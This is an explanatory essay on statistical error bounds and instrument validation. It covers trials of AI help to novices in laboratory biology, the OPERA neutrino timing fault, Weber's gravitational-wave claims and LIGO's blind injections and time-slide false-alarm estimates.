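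Equivalence tests normally have a margin on each side. A generic drug, for example, should be neither much stronger nor much weaker than the original. For safety, only the upper margin matters, because a chatbot that makes novices worse at virology does not increase the risk. The test is then whether the upper end of the interval is below M.

Suppose a regulator had decided before the trial that doubling the completion rate would matter. The confidence interval for the core sequence reaches 2.62, so the trial would not have shown that the help was smaller than a doubling. If the regulator had chosen a tripling, the trial would have shown that the help was smaller. The regulator must fix the margin beforehand because otherwise anyone could look at the interval and choose a margin just above it. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful.

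### How many participants would be enough

A rough formula gives the number of people needed in each arm to detect a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The values of z come from the normal distribution. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.645, and for a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, z₂ is 1.28. If 6% succeed without AI and 12% with it, the formula gives

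n = 8.57 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036 ≈ 386.

The trial would have needed about 770 people, five times as many as it had. At 156 hours each, they would have spent 120,000 hours in the laboratory.

Showing that the help is smaller than a given margin takes a trial of similar size. If AI makes no difference, about 270 people per arm would give a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling from 6% to 12%. Ruling out an increase by half, from 6% to 9%, would take about 1,070 per arm, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

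It may be easier to make the effect larger, as Michelson and Morley did by lengthening the light path. If a longer trial raised the internet arm's success rate to 30%, and AI doubled it to 60%, 43 people per arm would be enough to detect the doubling. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials and larger pilot studies for this reason. Easier tasks would also raise the success rate, but they would resemble building a virus less closely, so the trial would gain precision but lose construct validity.

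### Other people, models and tasks

Repeating the trial with 770 people would measure more precisely how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices with these tasks, but it would still differ from a real attempt in several ways. The participants in the original trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. They had received only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Trained biologists might benefit more, since they can recognise wrong advice and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

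Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where the AI arm had failed at the DNA task. According to the original records, 56 participants had requested the correct materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of manual skill. But the records counted anyone who had requested the correct items, even together with wrong ones, so they could only overstate how many people had chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable approach was therefore up to 41%, not 21%.

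So much of the failure was due to wrong choices that better advice could have prevented. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect that later trials could find more benefit. They base this prediction on the quality of the advice, and acknowledge that participants who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway.

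Trials on computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites one in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) treats that trial as complementary to the laboratory trial, because it tested knowledge and reasoning while the laboratory trial tested physical work. It also notes that neither tested novices using AI to plan experiments that trained staff or laboratory robots then carry out.

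### Safeguards when help cannot be ruled out

Developers have to decide on safeguards before anyone has settled these questions. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. They treated the danger as real until the evidence excluded it, much as in an equivalence test.

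The main argument for this rule is that unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate questions, whereas missing ones could contribute to an epidemic that nobody could undo. Evidence of harm would also come late, so a developer that waited for a significant result would always be making decisions about old models. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 while the trial was still running.

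The rule also gives developers a reason to run good trials, because only a precise result can justify lighter safeguards. Under the opposite rule, a developer could learn little from a trial and still proceed. The AI developer Reflection made this kind of inference in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It gave novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either its own model Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. Citing the small sample and an outlier, it wrote that it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". But a small sample and an outlier widen the error bound, which is a reason not to draw that conclusion. The conclusion would have had better support if every plan had fallen far short of a workable one. Reflection says its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

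The objection to the rule is that whether a risk can be ruled out depends on the test as well as the model. A trial with ten people in each arm could not rule out that even a search engine doubles a novice's chances. Without a stated margin, the rule can therefore require safeguards for almost any model, however weak, and part of the burden falls on biologists with legitimate questions. The rule also treats a model that came close to a dangerous level in a precise test the same as one that nobody has tested properly.

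This objection is sound, but it supports setting the margin in advance, not treating an imprecise null result as evidence of safety. If a developer states before a trial how much help would matter and how low the trial's upper limit must be, others can check a claim that the result "cannot rule out" that much help. Until developers do this, the unequal consequences of error are a good reason to keep the safeguards.

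## The OPERA neutrino experiment: an error missing from the list

The biology trial's error bound was too wide to settle its question. A bound that is too narrow is more dangerous, because it makes a wrong answer look certain. OPERA, a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in central Italy, detected neutrinos sent from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA reported that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, with a total uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. A few months later, they traced the early arrival to a badly connected optical cable.

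Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass, and they interact with matter so rarely that most pass straight through the Earth. According to special relativity, they cannot travel faster than light. At the energies OPERA observed, their mass should slow them by less than one part in 10¹⁹, far too little to measure, so any measurable difference from the speed of light would have been a major discovery.

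### Timing neutrinos over 730 km

Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, calculated the velocity from a distance and a travel time. Surveyors measured 731,278.0 m between the detector and the point where CERN timed its beam, with an uncertainty of 20 cm. Light covers the full distance in about 2.4 million ns and 20 cm in 0.67 ns. The distance would have had to be wrong by 18 m to explain an early arrival of 60 ns on its own.

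The departure time was harder to measure. CERN produced the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in pulses lasting 10,500 ns, and nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. The physicists therefore recorded how the intensity of each pulse varied and added up the pulses that had led to a detected neutrino to get the expected pattern of arrivals. They then shifted this pattern in time until it best fitted the recorded arrivals of 16,111 neutrinos. From this shift they calculated how early the neutrinos were, with a random error of 6.9 ns.

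The clocks at the two ends also had to agree to within a few nanoseconds, but ordinary GPS receivers were accurate only to about 100 ns. In 2008 the teams installed atomic clocks and better receivers. Both ends compared their clocks with the same satellite at the same moment, so errors in the satellite's clock cancelled. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the equipment. The German metrology institute checked it with portable instruments and found an offset of 2.3 ns, which the physicists corrected.

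At Gran Sasso the time signal travelled from the surface to the detector through 8.3 km of optical fibre. To measure the delay, the physicists sent a signal out along this fibre and a second route at the same time, which gave the difference between the two delays. They then sent a signal out along the fibre and back along the second route, which gave the sum. From the sum and the difference they calculated a delay of 40,996 ns for the fibre, and a portable atomic clock carried between the two ends gave the same value.

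To keep their expectations from influencing the result, the physicists first analysed the data with outdated timing values from 2006, which gave a meaningless early arrival of 1,048.5 ns. They applied the corrections, which totalled 987.8 ns, only after the calibrations were complete. This left an early arrival of 60.7 ns.

### The uncertainty budget

Autiero (2011), in a CERN seminar with the same title as the paper, listed the known sources of systematic error.

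| Source of error | Uncertainty (ns) |
|---|---|
| Delay of the monitor that recorded the proton pulses | 5 |
| Simulation of the detector's timing | 3 |
| Response time of the detector's light sensors | 2.3 |
| Delay of the time signal within CERN | 2 |
| Neutrinos that interacted in the rock before the detector | 2 |
| Synchronisation of the clocks at CERN and Gran Sasso | 1.7 |
| Delay of the optical fibre at Gran Sasso | 1 |
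| Three other electronic delays | 1 each |
| Distance | 0.67 |
| Point where the neutrino formed | 0.2 |
| Total (root-sum-square) | 7.4 |

Combining this total with the random error of 6.9 ns in the same way gives √(6.9² + 7.4²), or 10.1 ns. The early arrival was therefore 6.0 standard deviations from zero, or "six sigma". If the errors are normally distributed, a deviation at least that large in either direction happens about twice in a billion measurements. Particle physicists conventionally require five sigma to claim a discovery.

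The result did not depend on combining the systematic errors by root-sum-square. Their worst-case sum is 20.9 ns, which would still leave an early arrival of 40 ns, nearly six times the random error. If the list of errors was complete and their sizes were right, the neutrinos had travelled faster than light.

### The supernova of 1987

There was already strong evidence against that conclusion. In 1987 detectors on Earth recorded neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, and astronomers saw its light at nearly the same time. The speeds of the neutrinos and the light therefore differed by at most 2 parts in a billion, or about three hours over that distance. OPERA's result implied a difference of 25 parts in a million, which would have brought the star's neutrinos to Earth four years before its light.

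The comparison was not entirely fair, because OPERA's neutrinos were of a different type and had on average about 1,700 times as much energy. Perhaps only energetic neutrinos exceed the speed of light. If the excess speed were proportional to energy, the supernova neutrinos would have had 1/1,700 of OPERA's excess, which is still seven times the limit. But the excess would have been far too small to notice in 1987 if it grew with the square of the energy.

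OPERA's own data counted against such a steep increase. Adam and colleagues had split some of their neutrinos into two groups with average energies of 13.9 and 42.9 GeV (billion electronvolts). The more energetic group arrived 14 ± 26 ns earlier than the other, whereas a square law predicted almost 100 ns. An excess that appeared only above some energy and then stayed constant would have fitted both experiments. The supernova was therefore a good reason to doubt the result, but it could not refute it.

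The OPERA physicists offered no theoretical interpretation and wrote that they would keep looking for "possible still unknown systematic effects". In Science in the net's *Neutrino OPERA experiments*, OPERA's Antonio Ereditato asked other physicists for ideas and hoped for independent measurements. In February 2012, the collaboration reported two possible faults, neither yet confirmed, according to Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012). One would have made the neutrinos seem to arrive too early, and the other too late.

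### A loose connection and a fast clock

Adam and colleagues explained both faults in the corrected version of their paper. In December 2011, after the year's run had ended, they measured the delay in the optical fibre again and found it was 73 ns longer than in 2006. The badly connected cable let too little light reach the receiver, which turned each light pulse into an electrical one. With less light, the electrical signal rose more slowly and took longer to reach the level that triggered the clock. When the physicists restored the connection, the delay returned to within 2 ns of its old value.

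While the fibre fault lasted, OPERA's clock ran 73 ns late, so it recorded every neutrino as arriving 73 ns too early. The other fault was an oscillator that ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, producing an error that grew from zero to 74 ns between clock resets, which happened every 0.6 seconds. This made the neutrinos seem late, but by less than the fibre fault made them seem early. Correcting only the fibre fault would have changed the result from 60.7 ns early to 12.5 ns late. Correcting the oscillator as well, along with smaller changes such as 2.2 ns for the Earth's rotation, brought the result to 6.5 ns early, with a random error of 7.4 ns and a systematic error of about 8 ns. This is consistent with the speed of light.

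The original budget included the fibre, with an uncertainty of 1 ns. That figure was reasonable for 2006 and 2007, when two methods gave the same delay. But the budget had no entry for a change in the delay after those tests, and the neutrino data came from 2009 to 2011. Eisenhart required statistical control to guard against such changes. The physicists raised the fibre's uncertainty to 3.7 ns in the corrected budget, based on how much the timing had varied while the fault was present.

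### Muons through both detectors

The new measurement of the fibre showed that there was a fault in December 2011, but not when it had begun. To find out when, the physicists used a second detector in the same laboratory, LVD (the Large Volume Detector), about 160 m from OPERA. Cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere produce muons, charged particles that can pass through a great deal of rock. Most reach the laboratory from above, but in one direction the mountain is thin enough for some to arrive almost horizontally. One of these near-horizontal muons passed through OPERA and then LVD about once every four days.

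*Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) compared the times that the two detectors had recorded for 306 such muons between 2007 and March 2012. A fixed error in either clock would have added the same amount to every difference, so the comparison could reveal a change in timing even if neither clock was exactly right. The difference averaged about 580 ns until April 2008, stayed within a few nanoseconds of 669 ns from September 2008 to the end of 2011, and fell to 567 ns after the repair. LVD's three sections had separate clocks, which stayed synchronized with one another, so the change must have come from OPERA.

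The physicists calculated a shift of 73 ± 9 ns, which agrees with the direct measurement of the fibre. The agreement depends partly on how they grouped the data. They counted the 23 muons from May to August 2008 as coming before the fault, although their average of 628 ns lies between the earlier and later values. Without those muons, the shift would be about 91 ns. The comparison is therefore better evidence that OPERA's timing changed in mid-2008 and changed back after the repair than of the shift's exact size.

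LVD and OPERA originally planned to use these data to look for very large showers of cosmic rays. Between the shift and the end of 2010, they recorded 135 of these muons, so comparing the clocks could have revealed the shift before the announcement.

An uncertainty budget bounds only the errors listed in it. An end-to-end check compares the output of the whole apparatus with something known, so it can also reveal unlisted errors. The muon timings tested OPERA's fibre, oscillator and electronics together. They also showed the oscillator's drift, at 114 ± 14 ns per second, compared with 124 ns per second measured directly. The muons could not be used to test the equipment at CERN, so this check covered only half of the timing chain.

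The checks of 2011 missed the fault because none of them compared the whole chain with anything outside it. The physicists found no significant difference between day and night, between seasons or between years, but the cable was loose throughout. They also shifted simulated arrival times by a known amount and recovered the shift to within 0.3 ns. This tested the statistical analysis but not the fibre, because the arrival times were simulated. Gravitational-wave researchers plant signals in the detector itself, which tests much more. In October and November 2011, CERN sent pulses only 3 ns long so the physicists could time each neutrino separately. This ruled out errors in matching the patterns, but the time signal still came through the same loose connection.

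ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, used its own timing system to measure neutrinos from the same CERN beam and first found an early arrival of 0.3 ± 4.9 ns. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Baiboussinov and colleagues, 2012) reports 0.10 ± 0.67 ns for 25 neutrinos timed in May 2012, with additional GPS receivers at both ends. These uncertainties cover only random error, but hiding an effect as large as the one OPERA had reported would have taken a systematic error of close to 60 ns. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, in June 2012 Borexino, ICARUS, LVD and OPERA all reported results consistent with the speed of light.

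### How often stated bounds fail

Physicists have long underestimated their errors. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light with later, more accurate ones. They found that the stated uncertainties had consistently been too small, and likened this to the overconfidence psychologists find when people estimate uncertain quantities.

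Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, studied the problem on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. He divided the differences between repeated measurements of the same quantity by their stated uncertainties. If those uncertainties were right and the errors normally distributed, two results would differ by five sigma or more only about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Such disagreements were up to 100,000 times more frequent, which at the upper end is about 6% of comparisons.

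The differences often came close to a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a normal distribution in the middle but falls off far more slowly. Under a normal distribution, a five-sigma deviation is about 80,000 times rarer than a two-sigma one. Under a Cauchy distribution with the same nominal scale, it is only 2.3 times rarer. Raising the required number of sigmas therefore gives much less protection than it would if the differences were normally distributed.

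Medical researchers estimated their uncertainties about as well as physicists did. Bailey still considers the five-sigma convention workable in particle physics, because measurements there improve quickly. His counts are an imperfect record of failed bounds. When two results disagree, at least one may have an error outside its bound, but they may also have measured slightly different things, such as the effect of a drug in different groups of patients. The counts also leave out errors that all the measurements share.

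"Dark uncertainty" is metrologists' term for the part of the scatter between results that the stated uncertainties do not explain. *Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for the width of tiny lines like those on computer chips. Three methods had given widths of 12.9 ± 0.3 nm (millionths of a millimetre), 13.4 ± 0.2 nm and 12.6 ± 0.3 nm. Each range was supposed to have 95% coverage, but the second and third do not overlap.

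If all three methods are assumed to be unbiased, combining them narrows the range, as averaging repeated readings would. Dixson and colleagues instead used a random-effects model, which assumes that each method has its own unknown bias and estimates the typical size of these biases, called the dark uncertainty, from the disagreement between methods. The model gave a width of 13.0 ± 0.8 nm and a dark uncertainty of 0.5 nm. Assuming no bias gave a range up to five times narrower. An industry roadmap sets a target uncertainty of ± 0.17 nm by 2028 and recommends combining methods to reach it.

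With only three methods, the dark uncertainty is poorly known, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.3 nm, and it covers only errors that differ between the methods. We can't infer from one case how common such disagreements are, but this one shows how much a bound can change once someone compares methods. OPERA's first result came from a single timing chain, so the physicists had no second value from which to estimate the dark uncertainty.

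### What to infer from five sigma

A nominal five-sigma result is good evidence that something other than the listed errors produced it, either the claimed effect or an unlisted error. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 experiments as complicated as OPERA has an undetected fault large enough to produce such a result, and that 1 in 10,000 claims as surprising as faster-than-light neutrinos is true. Among a million such experiments, about 10,000 would report a false effect and 100 a real one. With these assumptions, the chance that a reported effect is real is about 1%, even though random error has been practically excluded.

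The same result would deserve much more trust if the claim were less surprising. If half of such claims were true, the effect would have about a 99% chance of being real. A sceptic therefore need not distrust every five-sigma result, but should ask how likely an unlisted fault is compared with the claim.

Collecting more data of the same kind barely helps. Ten times as many neutrinos would have raised OPERA's result from six sigma to almost eight without correcting the error caused by the loose cable. A second experiment with separate equipment helps far more. If it also had a 1 in 100 chance of a large fault, it would confirm only about 100 of the 10,000 false effects, roughly the same as the number of real ones. Even fewer false effects would be confirmed if the two experiments also had to agree on the size of the effect, since two unrelated faults would rarely produce the same number.

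## Gravitational-wave detectors: testing the instrument with planted signals

In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves. Albert Einstein had predicted in 1916 that these waves would slightly stretch space in one direction and squeeze it in another as they passed. Although Weber had used two separate detectors from the start, nobody else could reproduce his result, and by 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected it.

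Each of Weber's detectors was an aluminium cylinder weighing more than a tonne, which a passing gravitational wave should make vibrate very faintly. Heat keeps such a bar vibrating anyway, so a single bar could not show that a wave had passed. Weber set up a second one near Chicago, about 1,000 km away, and counted the moments when both signals rose above a threshold at the same time. To estimate how many coincidences to expect by chance, he delayed one record relative to the other and counted again. He found more coincidences without the delay.

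Several groups in the United States and Europe built their own bars and found no such excess. David Douglass of the University of Rochester also discovered a programming error that had produced nearly all the coincidences on one of Weber's tapes. Weber had reported an excess of coincidences between his bar and Douglass's as well, but the two groups had labelled their records using different time zones. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* recounts that he had compared records taken four hours apart, so no wave could have caused that excess. Richard Garwin of IBM, whose own bar had detected nothing, wrote in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged* that Weber's group had published "no credible evidence at all".

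### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists on both sides and argued that the failed replications could not settle the dispute by themselves. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but the detectors were built to find out whether the right result was a signal or silence. If strong gravitational waves were reaching the Earth, the bars that found nothing were bad detectors, and if they were not, Weber's was a bad detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. According to the summary in *The experimenters' regress* (Godin and Gingras, 2002), he concluded that scientists have no formal criteria, independent of the outcome, for deciding whether an apparatus works. In his view, such disputes end when scientists agree on whose results to take seriously.

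Experimenters calibrated their bars by giving them small electrical pulses of known energy and checking whether the analysis detected them. Weber's analysis did worse on this test than his critics' analysis, because his registered only changes in the strength of the vibration, while theirs also registered changes in its timing. Weber admitted this, but answered that real waves might differ from the test pulses. Collins argued more generally that calibrating with a substitute signal assumes the substitute acts on the detector as the real signal would, and that nobody can check this assumption if nobody has ever observed the real signal.

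### Franklin's reply

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experiment in Physics*, the physicist and philosopher of science Allan Franklin argues that physics is a reasonable enterprise based on valid experimental evidence. He replies to Collins that experimenters can have good grounds for trusting an apparatus without knowing the answer to the disputed question.

He lists several such grounds. The apparatus may reproduce well-known phenomena, or artefacts that the experimenters already know to be present. The experimenters may intervene and see the change they predicted, rule out the other plausible explanations one at a time, or get the same result with a different kind of instrument. A well-tested theory may explain how the apparatus works, or independently predict the result. They may show statistically that chance is an unlikely explanation. Sometimes the data themselves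 are hard to explain as a fault in the apparatus. Galileo's telescope could have produced spurious specks of light near Jupiter, but it could hardly have made them move in regular orbits, as moons do.

Franklin also thinks Collins generalised from an unusual case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he calls the gravitational-wave experiment "not at all typical", because in most experiments the calibration signal is clearly adequate. A chemist can calibrate a spectrometer with the known spectrum of hydrogen before measuring a new compound, because the spectrometer responds to a given wavelength of light in the same way whatever the source. Collins had also studied scientists trying to copy a laser. They often failed, but he acknowledged that they were never in doubt about whether a finished laser worked.

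Franklin's reply is strongest on Weber's own case. The critics analysed their data with Weber's preferred method as well as their own and still found no excess, so their null result did not depend on which method was better. The programming error and the four-hour mistake were errors whether or not gravitational waves exist, so even a firm believer in Weber's waves had to accept that those coincidences were no evidence for them.

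### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has turned this kind of criticism into a general rule. Mayo (2024) starts from the principle that we have no evidence for a claim if nobody has done much that would have revealed a flaw in it. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) states the full severity requirement: data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have produced evidence against it if it were false. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* quotes a 1996 version, in which a test is severe if a false claim would be very unlikely to pass it. If a false claim would pass one time in twenty, the severity is 95%.

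Weber's test was not severe, because his procedure could evidently find an excess without any gravitational waves. It had found one in records taken four hours apart. Similarly, OPERA's comparison of day with night did not test for the loose cable.

Mayo's rule implies that an instrument's validation is part of the evidence. If two laboratories record identical signals, but only one has measured how often its detector gives false alarms, only that laboratory has good evidence of a wave. Likewise, an automated grader's marks for an AI system are weak evidence until someone has checked the grader against known answers.

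The probability that a claim is true depends on how plausible it was beforehand as well as on how severely it was tested. A test can be severe for one error and useless for another, which is presumably why Mayo's definition includes claims that are "specifically flawed". Each possible error therefore needs its own test. A claim to have detected a gravitational wave could be wrong because chance noise looked like a wave, because an outside disturbance shook both detectors, or because the analysis was faulty. A claim that no waves arrived could be wrong because the analysis would have missed them.

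### The planted signal of 2010

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors 3,000 km apart, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. Each is a modified Michelson interferometer with arms 4 km long. The first gravitational wave LIGO detected, in 2015, changed the difference in length between the arms by at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m, about 1/400 of the diameter of a proton.

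Physicists calibrate the detectors by using the pressure of light from an extra laser to move the mirrors slightly. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016) reports an uncertainty of less than 10% in the size of a signal and describes two other methods for checking the calibration. Physicists can also use the same laser to move the mirrors in the pattern a real wave should produce.

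These tests do not check the people who decide whether a signal is real. LIGO and its Italian partner Virgo therefore arranged a blind test for their earlier detectors. According to LIGO, a few members could secretly plant signals in the data, and everyone else knew only that there might be none, one or several.

On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors. The scientists on duty recognised the rising "chirp" expected when two very dense objects spiral into each other, and alerted astronomers, who found nothing unusual with their telescopes (Hayama, 2011). The signal became known as the Big Dog, after the constellation Canis Major. A loud burst of noise had occurred at Livingston nine seconds before the end of the chirp, but the signal remained when the analysts removed the burst and repeated the analysis. They estimated that chance noise would produce so strong a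 signal less than once in 7,000 years.

Fairhurst (2012), in *The Big Dog "GW event"!*, recalls that the collaborations had already approved a paper announcing the discovery when their managers revealed that the signal was fake. According to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*, they did so at a joint meeting on 14 March 2011, six months after the signal. The secrecy was useful because it gave everyone a reason to doubt. LIGO (2017) said in a talk that anyone hoping for a Nobel Prize had to consider that the event might be fake, and anyone who thought it was fake and preferred to sleep, that it might be real.

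Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, judged the exercise a success. The analysts had found the signal, and their estimates of its time, sky position and most other properties were consistent with what the secret team had planted. The test covered everything from the motion of the mirrors to the decision to publish.

The test also exposed weaknesses. According to Hayama, a second search, which looked for bursts of any shape, estimated a false-alarm rate of one in 3.27 years, too high to meet its detection threshold of one in eight years. The planted signal was also faulty because the secret team had used old software that reversed the sign of one detector's data. The review *Gravitational Waves* (2012) attributes some puzzling results in the analysis to this software. In an earlier blind test, a rule for discarding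 data recorded during high seismic noise vetoed a planted signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) says the analysts would probably have pursued the candidate anyway.

A single success is weak evidence of how often the procedure would find such signals. A procedure that finds only 5% of them would still have a 5% chance of finding this one, so the 95% lower confidence limit on the detection rate is 5%. Physicists estimate detection rates with large numbers of simulated signals. For the 2015 search, they compared 100,000 simulated signals with the 250,000 waveforms they were searching for, and fewer than 1% of the signals lost more than 3% of their strength through an imperfect match.

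Finding a planted signal also does not show that noise could not have produced something similar. For that, the physicists needed a false-alarm rate.

### Time slides

The physicists measured the false-alarm rate with the time-slide method, a refined version of Weber's delay. They could not simply run the detectors with no waves arriving, as a chemist runs a blank, because nothing can shield a detector from gravitational waves. They also could not calculate the rate from a formula, because the noise includes irregular bursts, known as glitches, that do not follow a normal distribution.

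For each detector, the physicists first list the moments when the output resembles one of the predicted waveforms. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and takes at most 10 milliseconds to get from one site to the other. The physicists therefore look for pairs of moments, one from each detector, that match the same waveform and are within 15 milliseconds of each other, which leaves 5 milliseconds for timing errors.

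They then shift all the times from one detector by a tenth of a second and look for pairs again. The two moments in any pair they now find were really about a tenth of a second apart, too long for a single wave to have caused both, so the pair must have arisen by chance. The shifted records therefore serve as an artificial blank, with the same noise as the originals but no pairs caused by a wave.

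Shifting by two tenths of a second gives another blank, and further shifts give more. If n chance coincidences at least as strong as the candidate occur in a total artificial observing time T_b, the false-alarm rate is about n/T_b. This estimate requires no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution.

The Big Dog analysts first tried 100 time shifts and found no coincidence as strong as the candidate, which showed only that the false-alarm rate was below one in 23 years. They then made every possible shift in five-second steps over four months of data. This produced 200,000 years of artificial observation and five coincidences at least as strong as the candidate, a rate of one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories, any of which could have produced a false alarm, they multiplied the rate by six and got about one in 7,000 years.

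All five coincidences paired the planted signal at Hanford with unrelated noise at Livingston. A strong signal can therefore raise its own estimated false-alarm rate, which makes the estimate conservative.

### The false-alarm rate of GW150914

On 14 September 2015, LIGO's rebuilt detectors recorded a signal that reached Livingston about 7 milliseconds before Hanford. It was named GW150914 after the date. Many physicists first assumed someone had planted it. Keith Riles, a LIGO physicist at the University of Michigan, recalls that the injection team said it had planted nothing, and a colleague then asked for confirmation.

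In *GW150914*, Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016) analysed data from 12 September to 20 October. Both detectors ran together for 18.4 days in that period, and the researchers kept 16 days after excluding unstable periods and known disturbances. Sixteen days contain about 14 million steps of a tenth of a second. Each shift gives another 16 days of artificial observation, so 14 million shifts give about 600,000 years. The paper reports 608,000 years.

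No chance coincidence in all that time was as strong as GW150914, so the physicists could only set an upper limit. They counted the rate as less than one in 608,000 years. But they had sorted the waveforms into three classes and searched each one, which gave noise three opportunities to produce a false alarm, so they multiplied the limit by three:

3 / 608,000 years ≈ 1 / 203,000 years.

The chance of such a false alarm within the 16 days was therefore below about 2 in 10 million, or 5.1 sigma. The rule of three happens to give the same limit for a different reason. None of the three classes contained a chance coincidence as strong as the signal, so the 95% upper limit on their combined rate is 3/608,000 per year.

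The next strongest candidate, from 12 October, had a false-alarm rate of one every 2.3 years, so 16 days of pure noise would have a 2% chance of producing at least one such event. The physicists did not claim it as a detection.

Sixteen days of data can support a statement about 203,000 years because accidental coincidences are far rarer than glitches. Suppose each detector had one glitch a day, at a random time, that looked like its part of GW150914. Glitches in the two detectors would fall within 15 milliseconds of each other only about once in 8,000 years. To produce a false alarm every 203,000 years, such glitches would have to occur about once every five days in each detector, so each detector's 16-day record would contain about three. Neither detector recorded anything else as strong as its part of GW150914.

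### What time slides assume

This reasoning requires the noise in the two detectors to be independent. A disturbance that affected both at once, such as a distant lightning strike, would create a coincidence in the real records but not in the shifted ones. The estimated false-alarm rate would then be too low, and more shifts would not reveal the problem.

The physicists therefore tested separately for disturbances that could affect both detectors. They exposed the detectors to magnetic fields, radio waves, sound and vibration, and measured the responses. The tests showed that any outside disturbance strong enough to imitate GW150914 would also have appeared clearly in the magnetometers, microphones and other sensors at each site. The sensors recorded nothing similar, and the disturbances they did record during that second could explain at most 6% of the signal's strength. This was a severe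 test for the kinds of disturbance the physicists had thought of, but it does not give a numerical probability for other kinds.

The calculation also treats the shifts as independent, although they all reuse the same 16 days. Abbott and colleagues checked this by comparing the number of coincidences in each shift with the number in the next. If the counts are independent, the variance of the differences should be 2 in the units they used, and they measured 1.996. This check compares neighbouring shifts, so it might miss some dependences among the 14 million.

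Finally, the physicists must not adjust the search after seeing the candidate. Weber's critics suspected him of choosing thresholds that made his excess larger. The LIGO physicists set up their search with data from before 12 September and froze the settings when the signal appeared.

A second analysis of the same data worked out how often noise in each detector reached a given strength and calculated the chance of a coincidence from that, without using time slides. It gave a false-alarm probability of 1.4 in 100 billion, assuming that noise was equally likely to match any waveform within a group. Without that assumption, the smallest limit the method could give was about 1 in 100 million. The physicists reported the weaker limit from the time slides.

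### How much of Collins's objection survives

Collins was right that a planted signal is only a substitute. LIGO's physicists cannot produce a detectable gravitational wave, so they push the mirrors with light, in a pattern calculated from Einstein's general theory of relativity. If real waves had a different shape, a search for the calculated patterns might miss them, and the Big Dog would not have revealed the problem.

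The objection therefore applies mainly to null results. After removing the Big Dog from the 2009–2010 data, Abadie and colleagues found no gravitational waves and set upper limits on how often pairs of neutron stars or black holes merge. Those limits hold only if real mergers produce waves close enough to the calculated ones. Weber's critics likewise could not exclude a wave of unspecified shape that all their methods would have missed.

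It has much less force against a detection, because the false-alarm rate of GW150914 came from the detectors' own noise, without any substitute signal. The result did not depend on the calculated waveforms either. The analysis that first detected the signal, within three minutes, searched for bursts of almost any shape. Its time slides gave 67,400 years of artificial observation and, after the same correction for three classes, a false-alarm rate below one in 22,500 years. Abbott also reports a version that did not require the frequency to rise with time, which found four chance coincidences at least as strong as the signal and gave a rate of one in 8,400 years.

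A low false-alarm rate shows that chance noise did not cause the coincidence, but it does not show that a gravitational wave did. The evidence for a gravitational wave was that sensor tests found no other disturbances and that the signal closely matched the waves general relativity predicts for two merging black holes. Someone who rejected both the theory and the sensor tests could still have doubted the detection in 2016.

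LIGO's detections became much harder to doubt in August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo detected waves from two merging neutron stars. About two seconds later, a satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky, and telescopes then found the fading source in a galaxy 130 million light years away. The satellite and the telescopes work on different principles from LIGO, so their evidence didn't depend on whether LIGO's detectors were reliable.

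## The Santa Clara antibody survey: false positives as large as the result

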